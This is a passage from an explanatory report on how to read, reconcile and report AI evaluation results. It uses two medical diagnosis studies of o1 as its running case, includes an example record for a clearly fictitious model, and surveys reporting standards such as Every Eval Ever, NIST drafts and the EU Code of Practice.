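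The two studies also agree that models do worse early in a case, when they have less information. Mass General Brigham quotes Arya Rao as saying that models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". The table shows the same pattern in the emergency department, for the physicians as well as the model. It gives the percentage of patients for whom each list contained the right or a very close diagnosis.

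| Notes from | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The model's score was lowest at triage, but its lead over the better physician was largest there. Some of the later improvement may come from reading other doctors' conclusions, since the admission notes included the hospital team's assessment and plan. Even the triage data contained a presumptive diagnosis.

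### What remains unexplained

Nobody knows whether doctors, scored under the same rule, would also fail most of the questions that the models failed or do much better. Rao and colleagues write that they didn't design their study to answer questions about human performance. Results on other questions are a poor guide, because whether models or doctors score higher can depend on the type of question. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that models matched or beat physicians on the factual questions in a prenatal diagnosis examination, but that the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician on the clinical vignettes.

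The second study compares o1 with only two physicians, both internists. At triage, o1's lead over the better physician was nine patients out of 76, or 11.8 points. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points, so the lead is barely larger than chance could easily produce. At admission, the lead was two patients, while the two physicians were seven patients apart. Two internists can't represent physicians in general, or emergency physicians who can see and question the patient. The study also didn't include patients who went home from the emergency department.

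Rao and colleagues attribute the failures to models settling on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't show this, because a model that selects every option fails just as often as one that selects too few. Testing the explanation would require separate counts of missing and extra diagnoses.

The effect of the graders is also unknown. In the first study, only one student scored each answer, so agreement between graders can't be measured. In the second, the two physicians initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. Since they seldom guessed which lists came from a model, their disagreements probably didn't favour either side.

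The main articles don't give o1's score on the textbook cases under the second study's rule, which would show how much of the gap comes from the rule and the question. The papers show that these two differences are enough to explain the gap, but not that they explain all of it.

### Choosing a number for a decision

A reader who has to act on the evidence needs to choose the number that fits the decision.

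For a dangerous capability, such as hacking, the most relevant score is the best one anyone has obtained with strong elicitation, because a low score may only reflect a weak setup. Rao and colleagues describe their results as baseline rather than maximal performance, so their 80% failure rate would not be reassuring if diagnosis were a dangerous skill. The best result can also go out of date quickly. On five vignettes about managing patients' care, GPT-4 had a median score of 42%, and o1-preview later scored 89%.

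The result in ordinary use is the appropriate estimate of expected benefit. On the same five vignettes, the median score was 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources, which suggests a benefit of about 7 points from giving physicians GPT-4. The 55-point gap between o1-preview and physicians with conventional resources doesn't measure such a benefit, because no physician in the comparison used o1-preview.

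Comparing safety requires counting failures by severity. If one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, all harmless, and another makes 40, ten of which could kill the patient, the second has the lower error rate but is more dangerous. Rao and colleagues' failure rate can't show this difference because it counts leaving out a minor illness the same as leaving out a fatal one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* separates results by urgency, which makes it more useful for comparing safety.

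Brodeur and colleagues' test of cannot-miss diagnoses is the most relevant safety result in the two papers. In about a quarter of the cases, o1-preview listed 62% or fewer of the dangerous diagnoses. It didn't do significantly better than attending physicians or trainees, although the paper's abstract reports that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. With only 18 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

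### Three sentences for a policymaker

A summary for a policymaker should give the result closest to the decision, explain why the other number doesn't contradict it, and state what the evidence supports. Suppose a health minister asks whether hospitals should use language models to help with diagnosis. An adviser could write:

A study published in 2026 gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the triage notes of 76 patients who were later admitted to a Boston hospital. The model listed the right or a very close diagnosis more often than two physicians who read the same notes. Another study reported a failure rate of over 80%. This doesn't contradict the first result, because the second study counted an answer as a failure unless it included every diagnosis that was still possible and no others, and it didn't test doctors for comparison. Neither study measured what happens to patients when doctors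 use these models, so the results justify trials under clinicians' supervision but not unsupervised use.

Both research teams would probably accept the last sentence. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in patient care, and Rao and colleagues recommend that clinicians supervise any use. If the minister were asking about a chatbot for the public, the adviser should instead start with a trial in which members of the public used one.

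## What a report must contain for others to reconcile it

If Rao and colleagues had published o1's individual answers to their textbook cases, a reader could have regraded those answers by Brodeur and colleagues' rule and explained more of the gap between the two papers. Every check, from the system to the publisher, depends on the report including information like this.

| Possible cause of a gap | What the report should give | A dispute where it mattered |
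|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model identifier, test dates, serving company, interface | o3 on FrontierMath |
| Effort | Reasoning setting, token limit, number of failed or cut-off answers | Grok 4's connection errors |
| Tools | Scaffold and its version, tools, internet access, memory limits | DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Cases | Source of the items, how the testers chose them, number and accuracy in each group | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index |
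| Human users | Who used the system and what they knew | Medical chatbots tested with the public |
| Population | Base rate, exclusions, language, dates | Epic's sepsis model |
| Contamination | When the items became public, the model's training cutoff | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
| Prompt | Full text, sampling settings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond |
| Answer format | Letter, number or free text; whether the model could ask questions | ChatGPT Health |
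| Grading | Answer key or rubric, grader's version and agreement with people, rules for partial credit and unreadable answers | The two diagnosis papers |
| Chance | Number of items, clusters and runs; error bar and what it covers | The 64 responses behind the 51.6% |
| Selection | Every variant, prompt and benchmark tried; funder and other interests | Chatbot Arena |

Even a report with all of this can leave a gap unexplained, so it should also include the individual answers. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from Stanford's HELM and compared each answer's score with the official record. This revealed two causes of disagreement that the average scores alone wouldn't have. On one test, the two runs used different questions despite following the same recipe, because the data-processing software changed the order of the rows. On another, the official record for the model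 Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero.

### One complete record

The record below is for an invented result. A university reports that Heron 2, a fictitious language model, chose the right level of care in 77.0% of written medical cases.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average accuracy of a single attempt, with no human user |
| System | heron-2-2026-09-14, through the developer's API, 3–5 October 2026, safeguards on |
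| Effort and limits | High reasoning effort, default temperature, 32,000 tokens per answer; no failed or cut-off answers |
| Tools and scaffold | None; no internet access |
| Items | 400 unpublished vignettes in English, two for each of 200 illnesses; six family doctors wrote them in September 2026, before testing any model |
| Case mix and accuracy | 80 emergencies (85%), 120 same-day cases (70%), 200 cases that can wait (78%) |
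| Prompt | Full text attached |
| Answer format | Free text in a single reply; the model could not ask questions |
| Grader | A named version of another model; on a sample of 100 replies, it agreed with a doctor on 93, and two doctors agreed with each other on 94 |
| Unreadable replies | 2 of 1,200, counted as wrong |
| Runs | Three, scoring 76.3%, 77.0% and 77.8%; the headline is their mean |
| Error bar | 95% range from 72.3% to 81.7%, with the two vignettes on each illness treated as a cluster (ρ = 0.3) |
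| Most serious errors | Under-triage in 15% of emergencies |
| Human comparison | 12 family doctors scored 74% on the same vignettes with the same grader |
| Everything tried | One model version and three prompts, which got 28, 30 and 31 right on 40 other vignettes; the testers used the last |
| Funding and interests | A public research council paid; the developer gave free access and had no say over publication |
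| Data | Marks public; vignettes and replies available to other testers under an agreement |

Suppose a hospital then reports 64% for Heron 2 on the same vignettes. Its record shows that the model ran at low reasoning effort and that the grading program couldn't read 12% of the replies and counted them as wrong. Of the replies the program could read, 73% were right (64 ÷ 88). If the unreadable ones were right just as often, the grading problem accounts for about 9 points of the 13-point gap, leaving about 4 for lower effort and chance.

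### Two shared collections of results

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, gives all test results the same layout, or schema. Each record covers one run and has five blocks:

1. The source, including whether the tester also built the model.
2. The model, and the company or program that served it.
3. The settings, such as the temperature.
4. The scores, including whether a higher number is better.
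5. The individual prompts, answers and marks, which are optional.

The project accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results, and it marks missing settings as missing instead of assuming a default. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, and contributors add corrections separately. The database therefore keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, with the harness used for each. It doesn't indicate which score is better, and it can't include runs that nobody submits.

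Evaluation Cards, the system behind the 2026 audit by Reuel and colleagues, combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks. It replaces a label such as "MATH" with a path of five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite index (if any), the benchmark, the subset and the metric. The path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" includes an index by Artificial Analysis and ends with accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500. Readers can then see that this score isn't comparable with a score on the whole benchmark.

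Each card also carries four signals. The first indicates when basic settings needed to rerun the test are missing. The second gives the share of 28 documentation fields that have an entry. The third shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, along with known risks of the benchmark. The fourth flags large gaps between scores from different setups or testers, but does not account for chance.

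The research view of a record lists each missing setting. The summary view, for policymakers, expresses the first signal as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This wording is less precise than the check behind it, which for ordinary tests requires only the temperature and the token limit, so a result can pass even if its prompt is not reported.

### Checklists for weapons tests and medical studies

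Some standards cover a single field in more depth. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary checklist for the tests developers run to judge whether a model's chemical and biological abilities could help someone make a weapon. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes samples of what its authors consider exemplary reporting. Outsiders can also use the checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) did with three developers' reports that predate it.

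Medicine has several reporting checklists. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or test language models for health care. CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and its items include the prompts, the dates of the queries and the route of access. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early trials in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Its items include how often the clinicians followed the system's advice, which mattered in the Kenyan clinics, but it came out before ChatGPT and has no items on prompts. These checklists aren't legally binding, but a journal can require authors to complete one.

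With a complete report, readers can see which differences to test, but someone still has to test them. For example, no reporting checklist could have shown how ChatGPT Health would have done in another answer format.

### Government guidance and the EU code

In January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a voluntary draft guide to benchmark testing, for public comment. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the guide recommends error bars and claims limited to what the benchmark measured. The guide also treats whether to allow internet access as an especially consequential choice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to consider publishing results for each item and transcripts of the model's work. The Princeton researchers want repeated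 runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision.

The NIST draft is less useful for tests that involve human users. A separate NIST draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) The uplift draft is open for comments until 22 February 2027. RAND's earlier guide, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), covers both uplift studies and benchmarks.

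*Best Practice* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the institutes they run, goes further on selection. It advises testers to record every setting they tried and discarded, and their reasons for the final choice. It also recommends checking a model grader against human graders on a sample of answers, and keeping full logs. It doesn't cover human uplift, and it refers readers elsewhere for most questions specific to agents.

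One of the guide's recommendations could make agreement between testers look stronger than it is. To detect a badly served model, the guide suggests comparing early results on two to five items with the developer's published score and investigating large differences. With five items and an expected score of 80%, the standard error is 18 points, so only a severe fault would stand out. Testers who look for faults only when their score differs from the developer's will also tend to end up close to it. A record should therefore list every correction and the score before each one.

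The only binding rules among these are in the European Union's AI Act. Developers can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), but they may choose another way, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risk", and developers who sign it must run valid and reproducible tests. According to the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must also be at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could do. According to its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they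 can't find such evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

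These powers help regulators more than readers, because developers send their full reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers don't have to identify certain choices as choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing.

| Standard | Legal force | Causes of disagreement it largely misses |
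|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | None | Unsubmitted runs; human users |
| Evaluation Cards | None | Chance; unpublished runs; hardware |
| STREAM | None | Everything outside chemistry and biology |
| TRIPOD-LLM, CHART | None, but journals can require them | Results that developers publish outside journals |
| DECIDE-AI | None, but journals can require it | Prompts and answer formats |
| NIST's benchmark draft | None | Human users |
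| International Network's guide | None | Human users; most questions about scaffolds |
| EU code | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Everyday abilities; anything the public can't see |

### What reports contain today

The audit by Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric path lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%, so at least 93.0% lacked both (95.6 + 93.9 − 96.5). Testers apparently seldom forget just one setting. Either they publish none, or the settings never reach the database.

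For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the collection has reports from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the developers' reports filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and the outsiders' filled in 16.6%. Developers do disclose some settings. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have described their SWE-bench Verified runs in some detail, but settings given in a footnote are hard to collect in a database. The comparison shows that outsiders' results are more often in a form that others can search and compare, though most of their fields are empty too.

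The audit also found little documentation of the benchmarks. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, or 3 of 28 fields. But the audit takes much of this information from a source that had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably has no description there. The 10.7% is a fair measure of what a reader can find in the database, but the benchmark's own paper may contain far more.

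Reporting gaps are worst for agent benchmarks, where they also matter most. Every agent benchmark result lacked the fields for the evaluation plan and limits, although the scaffold and its limits can change an agent's score by many points. The developer is also most often the only source for agent benchmarks (15.1%, against 0.8% for safety benchmarks).

The share of records that include a given detail depends on how it is averaged, as a test score does. Batzner and colleagues found that only 2% of the rows in their database identified the platform, meaning the company or service that ran the model. The figure rose to 27% when they gave each of the 31 reporting formats equal weight, because a few large sources with poor records dominate the row count. IBM Research writes that reports name the platform 2% of the time and settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time, but the 2% is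 a share of rows and the other figure seems to be an average over formats. Averaged over formats, the platform and the settings are reported about equally often, at 27% and 23%.

### Objections to disclosure

Good records cost money, particularly when they require repeated runs or people to check the grader. Recording the settings takes little work, because the harness already has them, and Every Eval Ever can convert the logs of three common harnesses automatically. Sharing results saves money on reruns. IBM Research puts the cost of rerunning everything in the database at up to $370,000, or about $1.60 for each of its 230,000 results. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost far more.

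Some good practices make the reported score less precise. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the items to choose prompts and settings, and the rest for the reported score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave about 50 of the 198 questions for the reported score, and the 95% range for a score of 77% would widen from 6 points either way to 12. A tester with a small benchmark would do better to choose the prompt using questions from elsewhere.

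Publishing test items can ruin a test, since later models may train on them. But others can check the case mix, the averaging and the error bars from a table of marks and group labels, without seeing any questions. Another solution is NIST's new programme, in which developers bring their models to a closed environment with unseen data, though it covers only image analysis so far (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Secrecy can also hide faults in the questions, as the errors in FrontierMath suggest, so a private test needs reviewers from outside the organisation that wrote it.

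For tests of dangerous abilities, the questions may be hazardous to publish, and so may the methods that got the best answers out of the model. A public report can still include the number of questions, the error bar and the grader's agreement with experts, because none of these would help anyone build a weapon. Developers can give the rest to a government institute, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* notes that several already do. The drawback is that the public has to trust the institute's judgement.

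Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding a scaffold's code than for withholding its version number. A developer that keeps its code private can also run the model in a public scaffold. Secrecy is a weak reason to omit token limits and temperatures, because they reveal little about how a model works.

The last objection is that nobody will fill in the forms. Reuel and colleagues share this concern, noting that documentation entered by hand has seldom caught on. They therefore collect most fields automatically, though this can only capture information that somebody has published. One of the few fields that relies on voluntary entries records whether a model or benchmark is still in use, and it was empty for every benchmark in the audit. This is discouraging, although the system is new and developers have had little time to respond.

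### Permissive and mandatory standards

A permissive standard accepts whatever information a tester has, while a mandatory one rejects incomplete reports or penalises the testers who submit them. Only a permissive standard makes sense for old results. If Every Eval Ever had required every setting, it would have excluded most of the results it now holds, including many that reveal disagreements. Reuel and colleagues' only penalty for an incomplete report is to show readers what is missing. They hope visible gaps will change how people report, but the developers' 0.0% suggests visibility won't be enough without pressure from someone whose approval developers need.

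If a mandatory standard has a long list of requirements, developers may publish fewer scores or fill in fields with phrases such as "standard settings". Standards can also become outdated. A list written in 2022, for example, would probably have left out reasoning effort. As a compromise for safety tests, Martino Lena proposes a public classification of the choices developers make, which would reveal those choices without dictating them.

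The same principle would work for capability scores. Journals, large customers and regulators could require a short set of fields for new results and allow "not recorded" as an answer, while databases continue to accept all results. A customer could refuse to rely on a score if the model's version is marked "not recorded". This would leave testers free to choose their methods and wouldn't require a new law.

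### Which fields to require first

The table ranks the fields by how much disagreement each would probably resolve. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence, because the effects come from well-known disputes and experiments rather than a random sample, and nobody has counted how often each cause produces a gap between scores.

| Rank | Field | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual answers and marks | Others can regrade, reweight and recalculate the score |
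| 2 | Rule for success, including number of attempts | About 74% or under 20% for the same answers; 93.89% or 17.60% for the same runs |
| 3 | Model version, effort, tools and scaffold | Differences of 20 to 35 points in several disputes |
| 4 | Source and mix of cases, and how the model received them | Losses of 25 to 37 points when models had to ask for the facts |
| 5 | Answer format, grader and unreadable answers | More than 20 points for some models, nothing for others |
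| 6 | Whether people used the system | Gaps of 12 to 60 points, but papers rarely leave this out |
| 7 | Number of items, clusters and runs | Shows whether a gap needs any explanation |
| 8 | Everything tried | A few points for the best of several variants; hard for outsiders to verify |
| 9 | Exact wording of the prompt and temperature | Usually a few points in current models, with exceptions |
| 10 | Funder and other interests | A reason to look harder, but not a measure of any error |

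Temperature is near the bottom of this list, yet it is one of the two settings that the audit requires for every result. A developer could report both and still omit most of what readers need to reconcile two scores. The audit's 96.5% is therefore the share of results missing basic information, and the share with enough information to resolve a dispute may be much smaller than the remaining 3.5%.

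Several of the most useful fields fit on one line, which press releases and news reports could also print. The line for the invented result would read: "Heron 2 (version of 14 September 2026, high effort, no tools): right level of care in 77.0% of 400 written cases, average of three runs, free-text answers, 95% range 72–82%."
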